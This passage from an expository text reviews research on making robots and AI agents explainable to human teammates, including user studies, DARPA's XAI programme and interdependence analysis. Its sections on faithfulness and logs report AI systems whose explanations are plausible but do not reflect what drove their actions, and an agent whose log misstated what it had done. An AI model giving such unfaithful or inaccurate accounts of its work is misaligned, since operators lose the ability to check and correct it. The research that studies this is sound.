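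In military work, the people watching a robot may include opponents. A movement that shows a soldier which door the robot is about to enter can also show an opponent waiting inside. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes how to plan motion for several observers at once, with paths that can be legible to some and deliberately illegible to others. This may work where the observers have different views of the robot. If a teammate and an opponent see the same movement and know the same possible goals, any path that informs one also informs the other, so the robot has to use a private channel to inform only its teammate.

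## Explaining learned controllers and language-model agents

A controller that learns by trial and error starts out acting almost at random, usually in a simulator. A training program scores the results and adjusts the controller so that actions that led to a high score, or reward, become more likely. After many thousands of attempts, the finished controller turns sensor readings into actions, usually with a neural network, which is a long chain of calculations governed by thousands or millions of numbers. None of these numbers stands for a reason such as "the corridor is flooded".

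The reward used in training also does not explain individual decisions. If designers rewarded the fire robot for finding people quickly, that explains why training favoured searching, but not why the robot took the stairs today. That choice may have depended on a heat source, a pattern in the smoke, or where the stairs were in the simulated buildings.

Sometimes there is hardly any reason behind a learned agent's action. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe an agent they trained to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment. They wanted to explain such a turn by showing that the agent would have gone straight on without the enemy. But whenever they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already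 visited or moved the player elsewhere, the agent's reactions made no sense and its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations. They compare it to an actor who storms out because the script calls for it, and who cannot say what would have happened in a different scene.

Other learned controllers are less brittle, and some learn to predict what will happen next and choose by comparing possible futures. Explanations can draw on those predictions. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues had 22 students assess agents in a strategy game. The 11 who could see an agent's predicted futures made 48 remarks about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 whose agent made no such predictions. Some of the difference may be only because the fuller display gave people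 more to talk about.

### Trees, clips, contrasts and confidence

One remedy is to use a controller that people can read. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the sensor readings and ends in an action. The fire robot's tree might test for a person-sized heat source and, if there is none, for an unsearched room on the same floor. When the tree is the controller, the branch it followed shows exactly why the robot took that action.

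Designers who want to keep a neural network can build a decision tree that imitates it. They record the network's choices in many situations, fit the tree to reproduce as many of them as possible, and test it on situations they held back. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call this general approach model induction. A tree that agrees with the network 95 per cent of the time is still wrong about one action in twenty, and those may well be the odd actions an operator would ask about.

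People can also learn about a controller from short clips of its behaviour. Many controllers estimate the future reward of each available action, so a program can select the moments when the choice matters most by finding large gaps between the best and worst estimates. The clips show what the controller does at those moments, but viewers have to work out why. Druce and colleagues' participants often got this wrong. When an agent only attacked the nearest enemy, people credited it with goals and tactics, and one thought an agent was "scared of the big enemies". Clear examples of good and bad behaviour side by side, each with a consistent explanation, helped to correct these mistakes.

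Operators often want to know why a robot chose one action over another. If the controller estimates each kind of reward separately, those estimates can explain the choice. Suppose the fire robot's estimates were as follows.

| Predicted reward | Stairs | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Time used | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Damage to the robot | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | +3 |

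The robot took the stairs, despite the extra time and risk, because it predicted that it would find more people there. The table does not show the reason for this prediction. Dodge and colleagues tested bars of this kind with 124 people, along with maps of the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's choice. Only people who saw both the bars and the maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw no explanation. The bars were more helpful than the maps for predicting the agent's next move, but success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

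Another kind of contrastive explanation describes what would have had to be different for the robot to stay in the corridor. To produce such explanations, Druce and colleagues changed one feature of a situation at a time, recorded what the agent did, and built a model of which features caused which actions. The features must be ones that people use. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, people want to hear that brighter clothing would have helped, but the system works on pixels. There are also usually too many true explanations. If the flowers died because nobody watered them, the gardener could have saved them, but so could the Queen of England. People easily see that only the gardener is worth mentioning, but researchers have not found a general way to program that judgement.

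A statement of confidence can warn people that a situation is beyond the controller's abilities. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest basing such statements on evidence from the task and on demonstrated performance. "Found the casualty in 31 of 40 simulated searches with this much smoke" is more useful to a commander than "78 per cent confident", because the commander can judge whether today's smoke is similar.

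### Building a house in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested what such explanations do for people who work with a robot they have not used before. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a simulated robot had to complete a four-level house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible. Both could collect wood and stone and make parts, but only the person could build. They passed materials through a shared chest and could not talk. The person could always see the robot's view of the game.

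Two small decision trees controlled the robot. One inferred whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and the other used this to choose the robot's next job. The researchers had designed both trees by hand, to stand in for trees that a machine might learn. They compared three displays:

- no explanation
- a status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- the trees themselves, with the active branch highlighted

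In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered questions on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The displays made no difference to perception, presumably because everyone could already see both players' views. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, and Paleja and colleagues report in an appendix that the tree improved it more than the phrase. The tree's advantage is partly to be expected, since some comprehension questions asked which features the robot took into account, and the tree listed them. Only the tree significantly improved people's ability to project what the robot would do.

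The other experiment measured whether explanations helped people build the house. Thirty people first built it alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different robots, though all three ran the same program. The researchers split them into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how fast they had built alone, although even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

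Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree gave them no clear benefit. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and slower still when they saw both of the robot's trees instead of only the one that chose its jobs. Paleja and colleagues think that experts already knew roughly what a helpful partner would do, so reading the display hindered them more than it helped. That seems plausible, but workload ratings did not differ between the displays. The groups were small, and the researchers chose the cutoff between experts and novices after seeing the building times.

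The tree therefore improved awareness the most but did not improve speed. Different people took part in the two experiments, so nobody knows whether those who understood the robot best were also those who were slowed down. Participants' opinions would not have revealed the problem, because both experts and novices rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations.

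### Teammates that people can change

People in the Minecraft experiments could read the robot's rules but could not change them. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let participants do both in Overcooked, a game where two players cook and serve soup. This time the trees were learned. Training began with soft tests that blended both branches, which allowed small adjustments, and then turned them into yes-or-no tests. A pruning step removed tests that could never change the outcome, leaving trees with only two or three endings.

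Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. The first group could edit the tree between rounds. The second saw the tree after a program had retrained it on their play. The third saw a fixed tree, and the fourth worked with that same tree without seeing it. The fifth worked with a neural network they could not inspect.

Seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit over playing without seeing it. A tree with three endings may be simple enough for people to learn by playing. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only see it. People who played with the neural network scored highest in the kitchen that required cooperation, and in the optional one they beat every group except those who could edit the tree. The network had also scored far higher than the trees in training, so the comparison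 is weak evidence about whether hiding a controller's rules does harm. In the optional kitchen, no group came near the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored by sharing ingredients.

Editing also takes skill. People who already knew about decision trees improved more over the rounds, and ratings of the editing screen ranged from good to very poor. A fire brigade could reasonably have a trained operator change the robot's rules after an exercise, but it could not reasonably expect a team leader to do so during a search.

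*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested live messages from a learned controller in the same game. The controller's upper layer chose a small job, such as fetching an onion, and its lower layer carried it out. The program turned the chosen job into a message, for example that it was going to fetch the onion. Of 38 people, 14 read the messages, 10 heard them in a synthetic voice and 14 got none.

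The messages did not significantly change the teams' scores, which averaged 114 with them and 125 without. But people who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent, rating the bond 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who read them and 4.7 among those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha trace this to the controller, which chose its job again at every step of the game. Each message was true when it appeared, but the agent might drop the job a moment later. One participant noticed that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". This was hard to miss when the messages were spoken, whereas some people in the text group overlooked them for several rounds. The voice itself may also have irritated people. A teammate who plans around an agent's message needs to know how long it will stay true.

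### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, provided much of the early funding for this research and launched its Explainable AI programme in 2017. The programme sought AI that could explain its rationale, convey its strengths and weaknesses, and give people an idea of how it would behave in future. Eleven teams built systems for intelligence analysts or for operators of autonomous machines, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, the evaluations would compare full, partial and no explanations, and measure people's mental models, performance, satisfaction and trust.

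The programme ended in 2021. A retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), restated its goal as helping end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarised the programme's user studies, which had about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they helped most when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting them could also worsen performance, as it may have done for the Minecraft experts.

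Druce and colleagues' final study for the programme shows how much explanations can help people. Players of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base and could hand half their troops to an AI. The researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it failed in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After studying explanations of recorded games, people chose better when to use the AI, and some positioned their own troops to draw enemies out of the bottom left. The planted failures followed a rule, but no explanation can give people such a rule for an agent like the one that played Amidar.

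Dodge and colleagues used flaws that had arisen naturally. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which people say what should happen, watch what does happen, and then discuss why. People who followed these steps reported about twice as many problems as people who had the same explanations without the steps (an average of 13.2 against 6.3), and a larger share of their reports were correct. Explanations seem to help people more when they have already committed to a prediction.

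### Plausible and faithful reasons

Anyone can ask an agent built on a language model for its reasons and get a clear answer, but the model can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason had anything to do with the action. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the listener, and faithful if it reflects what actually determined the action. Suppose the fire robot goes upstairs because robots in its training data usually took the first staircase they reached. If it said "I detected a possible casualty", the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. The commander would then wrongly expect the robot to ignore the next staircase if there is no heat source above it.

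Researchers cannot read the true reason directly from the model's internals, so they test faithfulness indirectly. One way is to change the situation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions them. In the fire, testers could erase the heat source from the robot's thermal image. If the robot still took the stairs, the heat source was probably not the reason.

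Testers can also measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes defining a faithful explanation as one that helps in this way, and finds that language models' explanations of themselves do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a version of this test for human observers, who guess a model's answer to a follow-up question with and without an explanation. They must predict the model's answer even if they think it is wrong.

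A stricter test is to change the explanation itself. If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, testers can replace "the corridor is blocked" with "the corridor is clear" and see whether the action changes. An explanation that accurately describes the behaviour but does not cause it could pass the prediction test and fail this one. A team leader could still rely on such an explanation to predict where the robot will go next, but an operator could not rely on correcting it to steer the robot.

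### Robots that write out their reasoning

The stricter test matters for robots because many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Newer versions write a description of the scene and a plan before the robot moves. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text can improve a robot's performance without faithfully describing how the robot chose its action.

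Researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. One version had received extra training that rewarded it for driving more like an expert. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene, and the researchers measured how far its planned path was from the expert's. The extra training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed much the same or got worse. Better driving is evidently not a sign of better reasoning, although this result does not prove that the reasoning had no effect on the path.

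Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether each step followed from the one before, from the camera image through the description and justification to the path. Using its scores in training made the driving model's reasoning more consistent. The driving model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to edited scenes, such as one where a fallen tree had been removed from the road. The researchers also show that a faithful model would pass all of these checks, but so could a model that chose its path in some other way and wrote a consistent explanation to go with it.

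*ARC* (2026) explains how this can happen. During training, a model can learn to write acceptable text and, separately, to choose its movements from the camera image alone. When the researchers trained it on text that connected the current situation, the intended effect and the next movement, the part that controls movement relied much more on the text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) applied the stricter test by replacing mistaken reasoning with reasoning that fitted the scene. In one example, a car that had been continuing through a turn slowed down after receiving the corrected text. But the paper warns that a model's reasoning can become accurate while its actions stay the same. At the fire, an operator might type "the corridor is clear", see the robot's next message agree, and then watch it continue up the stairs.

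Even when a robot follows its written plan, the result may differ from what the plan describes. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines this gap as the difference between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's movements. If a robot pushes a door and writes "door closed", it has only reported its plan, so someone still has to check that the door is closed.

Some designers use a separate language model to explain an autonomous system's actions. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a robot guide dog sends information about obstacles and, in some versions, its route to a language model, which writes a short explanation for the user. The language model can describe the route accurately if it receives the route, but it has no access to anything else that affected the robot's choice. The study measures how good people find the explanations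 and how much they trust the robot, and an unfaithful explanation could do well on both measures. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a chess assistant to show that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not they are correct.

Fluent explanations can nevertheless help people who are able to check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI. They got 72.5 per cent right when a language model explained the advice, compared with 48.5 per cent when they saw only the advice and 47 per cent when they also saw the AI's probabilities. Those given explanations also recovered from wrong advice more often than the other groups, but still less than half the time. An LSAT question contains all the information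 needed to check an argument about it, but people who receive a message from a robot on another floor rarely have what they need to check it.

### Logs and narratives

People can check an agent's narrative against a log of what it did and the evidence it had at the time, but it matters who writes the log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser and describes each step in text. In one attempt to order a pizza, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. The log was another narrative, divided into steps, and the evidence to check it against was the browser's own record of the cart.

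People also miss small errors in long logs. In this first study, 12 participants found the logs wordy and repetitive, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then tested three shorter summaries with another 12 people, who found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was "reasonable". A description of a sensible process can therefore reassure people about a step that the agent carried out badly.

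The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These are small studies of office tasks, but a tidy record could easily have the same effect on a robot's operator.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend that interfaces keep links to the evidence and let people correct the premises. At the fire, the message "possible casualty above the lobby" could link to the thermal image behind it and the time the robot took it. The image could reveal the boiler even to a commander who didn't know it was there. Separate software's record of the robot's motor commands and position would show whether the robot did what its messages described. The crew could use these records to establish when the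 robot left the corridor and what it had detected by then, but not why the controller turned that image into that movement.

A log of actions also leaves out what the agent did not do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people needed to know which sources the agent had never opened and what information it had looked for but not found. If the fire robot skipped the end of the corridor, its log could be accurate without showing this. The crew would spot the omission more easily if the log also listed the rooms the robot was supposed to search.

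## Fitting explanations to dependence and time pressure

A list of the rooms a robot should search is useful during a fire as well as afterwards, because someone on the team is relying on the robot to search each one. If the robot skips a room, that person needs to know quickly, while the others may not need to know at all. So before designers decide how much a robot should explain, they need to know who depends on it for what. Johnson and colleagues developed interdependence analysis to identify these dependencies, as part of coactive design.

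### Working out what each person needs to know

The designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists in a table what each one requires, such as knowledge, perception, strength, time or battery charge. The next columns show the options for dividing the work. Each option has one column for the team member who would perform the subtask and others for members who could support the performer. The performer's rating shows whether that member can do the subtask reliably, with occasional mistakes, only in part, or not at all. A supporter's rating shows whether that member can supply something the performer lacks, make the result more reliable, make the work more efficient, or offer no help. Colours mark the ratings, so the designer can easily spot where a supporter might make up for a performer's limitation.

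The designer has to provide for every required dependence, but can choose which optional ones to support. For every relationship worth supporting, the designer then works out who has to observe what, who has to predict what, and who has to be able to direct whom. With the fire robot as the performer, three rows might look like this:

| Subtask | Robot's ability | Who can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
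|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get through a closed fire door | None | Leader (required) | Leader sees which door the robot is waiting at | Leader knows how long it will wait | Robot can call the leader; leader can send it elsewhere |
| Decide whether a heat source is a person | Makes mistakes | Operator (more reliable) | Operator sees the thermal image and its location | Operator knows the robot will ask before it leaves the corridor | Operator's answer changes the route |
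| Search the corridor | Reliable | Leader (faster) | Each sees which rooms the other has searched | Leader gets a warning before the robot leaves a room unsearched | Leader can take over rooms or call the robot back |

In the row about the heat source, the operator can help only if they see the image and their judgement can change the robot's route. They also have to know that the robot will ask, or the only safe course would be to watch every image. Johnson and colleagues derive the same kinds of requirement from an earlier system by Terrence Fong, whose robot could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. It sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided by itself, which is sensible when the operator may be busy, provided the operator knows it will do so.

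The three rows require different amounts of explanation. The leader needs to know where the robot is stuck, but can learn in training that it cannot open doors. The operator needs the evidence about the heat source more than a sentence describing it. For the corridor, the leader mainly needs a warning that the robot is leaving, and the reason can wait. The leader got no such warning when the robot took the stairs, and a designer who had filled in this row would have listed it.

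A second table, with the leader as the performer, would give different requirements. For example, if the leader searches a room while the robot tests the air, the robot has to report its readings and be able to tell when the leader goes in.

The method also requires designers to check how each new feature affects the existing relationships. Johnson and colleagues learned the need for this in a 2013 DARPA competition, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Their team wrote a script that made the robot pick up a hose automatically. The script failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to check it. Playing the script one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement, let the operator see a mistake coming but not correct it. The script became dependable only once the operator could also change, repeat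 or skip steps. In the five hose trials, the team ran about 50 scripts, half of them with some intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

The team won the competition with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in their walking software, operators and much else. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without the method.

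### Silent, transparent and explaining robots

Designers can use an interdependence table to make a reasoned guess about what people need to know. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) tested how the effect of a robot's messages changes with the degree of dependence. In their online experiment, 72 people worked with a simulated robot called RescueBot to find eight victims and deliver them in a set order within ten minutes.

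Each participant played two versions of the task. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate place to deliver them. In the high-interdependence version, they shared all eight victims. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it had to ask the person for help.

Each participant worked with one of four communication styles:

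- The silent robot only asked for help when it needed it.
- The transparent robot also reported what it was doing and what it had found.
- The explaining robot added reasons, for example that it was moving to an area to search for a particular victim and because this was the closest unsearched area.
- The adaptive robot mostly gave each reason once and then left it out. It also cut some messages in the last five minutes.

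The researchers paused each task twice and asked eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and which victims it had found. The average scores were as follows.

| Communication style | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% |

With low interdependence, each of the three communicating robots produced significantly better awareness than the silent one, but with high interdependence, only the explaining robot did. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people who depend on a robot pay more attention to it, so bare reports add little to what they already notice.

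That may be part of the answer, but three of the eight questions differed between the two versions of the task. With high interdependence, two of them were about which victims the robot could not carry and which it could not identify. The explaining robot gave this information as its reason for asking for help. The silent robot's requests also offered hints, which may be one reason the scores of people working with it rose so much. Two questions make up a quarter of the score. If people with the explaining robot always got both right and people with the silent robot got them right 40 per cent of the time, that alone would produce a gap of 15 points, about as large as the one observed. The robot's limits were also easier to remember than its position, because they stayed the same while its position changed constantly.

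Communication style had no significant effect on team performance, which combined speed, the number of victims rescued and whether the order was correct. But better awareness was associated with better performance. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.27 more points of performance when interdependence was high, and 0.10 when it was low. Even if the association were entirely causal, a 15-point gain in awareness would raise performance by only about four points under high interdependence. With 18 people per style, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

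Adding explanations to transparency also did not significantly raise people's ratings of how well they understood the robot. All the communicating robots scored well above the silent one on these ratings and on trust, and there was no sign that their messages increased workload. Many of the robot's reasons were not very informative. For example, it explained that it was taking a victim to the drop zone because the victim should be delivered there for treatment. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may have added too little, and suggest testing other kinds, such as explaining why the robot took one action instead of another.

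One kind of explanation probably did help people divide the work. Participants who found victims left more of them for the robot to collect when it was explaining or adaptive than when it was silent. The researchers suspect this was because of a message saying that the robot was moving to an area to pick up a particular victim, since anyone who read it could leave that victim to the robot and do something else. Their scheme counts the purpose of a movement as an explanation, but here it worked much like a forecast of what the robot would do next.

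Trust and team performance were lower with high interdependence, and workload was slightly higher (39 out of 100, compared with 35). Interdependence itself may not have caused these differences, because the robot in that version was also less capable.

### Acting together and adjusting trust

A follow-up study in Verhagen's dissertation tested how a mistake affected people's trust under four kinds of dependence. Eighty people each searched for victims with RescueBot, 20 in each condition. In the first condition, the person and the robot could each do everything alone. In the second, the robot cleared obstacles and the person carried victims. In the third, they could choose to act jointly, which was four times faster, and in the fourth they always had to act jointly.

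RescueBot also advised participants three times about approaching rain. Anyone caught outside in extreme rain lost points and had to stand still until it passed. The first and third warnings were right, but before the second downpour RescueBot forecast light rain and advised people to carry on. It then explained what had gone wrong and apologised. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after each downpour.

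| Way of working | After correct advice | After wrong advice | After correct advice again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each could do everything alone | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Each had separate jobs | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Joint action optional | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Joint action required | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Trust fell in every group and then partly recovered. In the two groups with joint action, it fell by more than one point and was still significantly below its starting level at the end. In the other two groups, the remaining loss was not significant. Verhagen takes this as first evidence that acting jointly helps people calibrate their trust more accurately.

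Trust ratings changed more in the groups that acted jointly, but a larger change is not necessarily a more accurate one. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any single point, and the way of working had no significant effect on whether people relied on the advice appropriately. The reported averages imply that 58 of the 80 participants followed the first warning, 60 followed the wrong advice and 68 followed the last warning, although participants said they trusted the robot less by then than at the start.

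Participants also seem to have had no other forecast to compare with the robot's, so following its wrong advice was reasonable, even though the experiment counted it as inappropriate. People could not learn how well the robot predicted rain by carrying victims with it. A fairer test of the idea would use a mistake in the joint action itself. If the robot slips while helping to carry a victim, the person at the other end of the stretcher learns something about its grip that an onlooker might miss.

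### An alternative to remote driving

Verhagen applied some of these ideas in TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), a system for a physical robot used by firefighters. TEAMS proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice, and drives there by itself, so the operator doesn't have to steer by camera through smoke. The design drew on the knowledge of experienced firefighters. People who worked with the robot in person evaluated it, and non-experts and firefighting experts also evaluated it from recorded interactions.

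Explaining one destination at a time seems a good compromise for this job. Reading a reason for every turn would keep an operator nearly as busy as driving, while a single explanation at the start of the search would soon be out of date. The operator can also object to a proposed destination before the robot arrives. This fits Verhagen's finding that people in simulations of moral decisions wanted more involvement rather than a more autonomous agent.

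TEAMS still needs to be improved with users, its software needs optimising, and its operators need training because they have to learn to judge a proposed destination instead of steering. Operators no longer have to drive through smoke using a picture that shows almost nothing, but they may have only that same picture to check the reason for a destination.

### Volunteering information or waiting for questions

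A robot can volunteer its reasons or wait until someone asks. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) describe the attention each approach requires from people. To ask, people have to work out what they need to know, put it into words, send the question, watch for the reply and take it in. If the robot volunteers the right information at the right moment, they only have to notice it and take it in.

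Suppose reading a message takes a team leader 3 seconds, and asking for the same fact and getting the answer takes 12. A robot that volunteers the fact then saves time overall if the leader would otherwise have asked for it more than one time in four. Time pressure leaves that threshold unchanged but makes each second more valuable, so a robot should stop sending facts that the leader can do without.

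This calculation assumes that people ask when they need to, but often they don't. When Chiou and colleagues piloted their experiment, most people did not ask the robot for information at all. The people most affected by a change of plan may also be the least likely to ask about it. The leader searching the front rooms, for example, would have had no reason to ask about the corridor, because the leader believed the robot was still there.

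In the main experiment, 60 people worked with a robot that was exploring a partly collapsed building in Minecraft. They believed it was autonomous, but a hidden researcher was controlling it. Participants watched its camera feed, exchanged typed messages with it, and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper map. The robot sometimes had to depart from the agreed route, and Chiou and colleagues varied whether and when it explained why across four groups. The first group got the reasons without asking and could ask for more. The second got them only on request. The third also got them only on request, but had begun its training by asking the robot a question, to encourage the habit. The fourth got no reasons, and the robot answered requests for them with an apology. All four groups received ordinary updates, such as which room was next.

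The training made people ask more questions, but mostly about the robot's location and progress, not its reasons. It did not help them find more victims or draw more accurate maps. Asking questions may have taken attention that the most talkative group needed elsewhere, since typing competes with marking a map and reading with watching a camera picture.

Chiou and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of explanation worked best for teams, with the robot offering information unprompted and people asking for more when necessary. This advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than their conclusion suggests. The four groups did not differ significantly overall in victims found, map accuracy, workload or trust. The group that got reasons without asking drew more accurate maps than the group with the extra training, but did not differ from the group that never got reasons.

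The finding about a moderate amount comes from a separate analysis that pooled all the groups. It counted only the reasons the robot gave in answer to "why" questions, and treated volunteered reasons as ordinary unrequested information. Performance and map accuracy were both best at a moderate number of answers, about one per 20-minute mission if the figures are taken at face value. The results for unrequested information conflict: as the amount increased, map accuracy rose and then fell, but the number of victims found fell and then rose. Someone who asks "why" several times may already be lost, so the questions could be a sign of poor awareness rather than its cause.

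The exchange worked better when information flowed in both directions. Teams found more victims when the person volunteered information and the robot asked for it, although their assigned roles suggested the opposite. This matches the interdependence table, where the robot needs to know the leader's progress as much as the leader needs to know the robot's.

The robot's reasons may not have been very important in this building, because a participant who saw rubble on the camera did not need to be told why the robot had turned round. The result might be different if the robot had left the route because of something only it could detect. The hidden researcher also volunteered more information in some groups than in others, so the groups differed in more than their explanations.

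Lacking information can also add to people's workload. In a later experiment in a similar Minecraft building, the robot got stuck, overheated or lost its camera signal, and people had to work out why it had stopped. Some had a live map and status icons, some could question the robot about the problem, some had both and some had neither. People with neither had the poorest awareness and reported a higher workload than the two groups with the map and icons. Having both kinds of help was not significantly better than having one.

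### Adapting to the person and the clock

No fixed amount of explanation will suit everybody on a team, or even one person for a whole search. Verhagen suggests that a system could give bare reports to people with a high workload and explanations to those who know little about it. It could also adjust its messages to whether acting jointly with it is required or optional. These proposals can conflict. A leader who first saw the robot this morning and is now crawling through smoke knows little about it but has no time for explanations, which would be more useful in training or in the review after the fire.

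The adaptive robot in the 2022 experiment is a modest test of such ideas. It gave most reasons only once, and people's awareness scores were within three points of those with the robot that repeated its reasons. When interdependence was high, the explaining robot had a statistically significant advantage over the silent one, but the adaptive robot did not. Verhagen and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to repeated explanation, but the two-point gap between the adaptive and explaining robots is too small to show that repetition mattered.

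The experiment provides much less evidence about time pressure. The adaptive robot cut its messages only when fewer than five minutes remained, but both pauses for questions came in the first five of the ten minutes, so the awareness scores cannot show what people missed after the cut. The cut was also slight, since the robot mainly stopped announcing that it was searching a whole area or carrying a victim to the drop zone.

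Time remaining is a crude measure of how busy people are. In the game, time ran out at the same rate for everyone, but at a fire the leader may be overwhelmed while the operator outside is waiting. A robot that adapts to each person has to estimate that person's workload, and its estimate can be wrong. It also has to time its messages well, because a message must stay true long enough for someone to act on it. The spoken messages in Fernandes and Sardinha's cooking game often became outdated before anyone could act on them.

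Recent research has looked at adapting the robot's autonomy as well as its messages. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, found that the effectiveness of human-robot teams depended more on keeping a meaningful role for people than on maximising the robot's independence. The robot's autonomy could then vary with the task, the operator's capacity and the mission's demands. The review also cites a warning that people may become less able to notice and respond to failures as a robot's autonomy increases.

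The two kinds of adaptation can work against each other. Suppose the fire robot detects that the operator is busy, so it chooses its own routes and sends fewer messages. The operator then knows less about the robot while it is making more decisions alone. The operator also could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had changed or that the robot had left something out. A designer can limit this risk by using the interdependence table to mark messages that the robot must always send. When people are busy, the robot could leave out its reasons and routine progress reports, but it would still have to warn the leader before leaving a room unsearched.

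## Building shared understanding across a whole team

A warning from a robot usually reaches only one person. Jennifer Casper and Robin Murphy studied the rescue robots used at the World Trade Center in 2001 and found that the robots exchanged information only with their operators, who had to pass it on to everyone else. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* (Fout and Ploski, 2018) cites this as a problem that military units with robots will also have to solve. Improving the operator's screen isn't enough, because the rest of the team still knows only what the operator tells them.

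### A message on its way to headquarters

Imagine that the fire robot sends a good message before it climbs the stairs, and that people then pass the news along by radio.

| Link | What the message contains | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to operator | Possible casualty above the lobby, seen at 14:02. Leaving the corridor with rooms 7 to 9 unsearched | |
| Operator to team leader | Robot has a casualty upstairs and is going up | The word "possible", the time and the three rooms |
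| Team leader to commander | Robot has finished down here, casualty upstairs | The fact that the leader only inferred that the robot had finished |
| Commander to headquarters | Ground floor clear, one casualty located on the upper floor | The fact that a machine made the detection and nobody has confirmed it |

Nobody in this chain lied or was especially careless. The operator didn't mention the three rooms because they were plainly visible on the screen, and it is easy to forget that others can't see the screen. The leader had learned that the robot finishes a floor before leaving it, and so took the short message to mean that the corridor was done. The commander's report form had a box for casualties located but none for heat sources that might be casualties. Headquarters now has a record that omits the three unsearched rooms, so the next crew could walk past them. Information about the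 origins of the intelligence report on the Chinese ship seems to have been lost in much the same way.

The robot's message was already complete, so a better explanation from it would not have helped. Information was lost between people, depending on what each person assumed the next one knew.

### What the team needs to have in common

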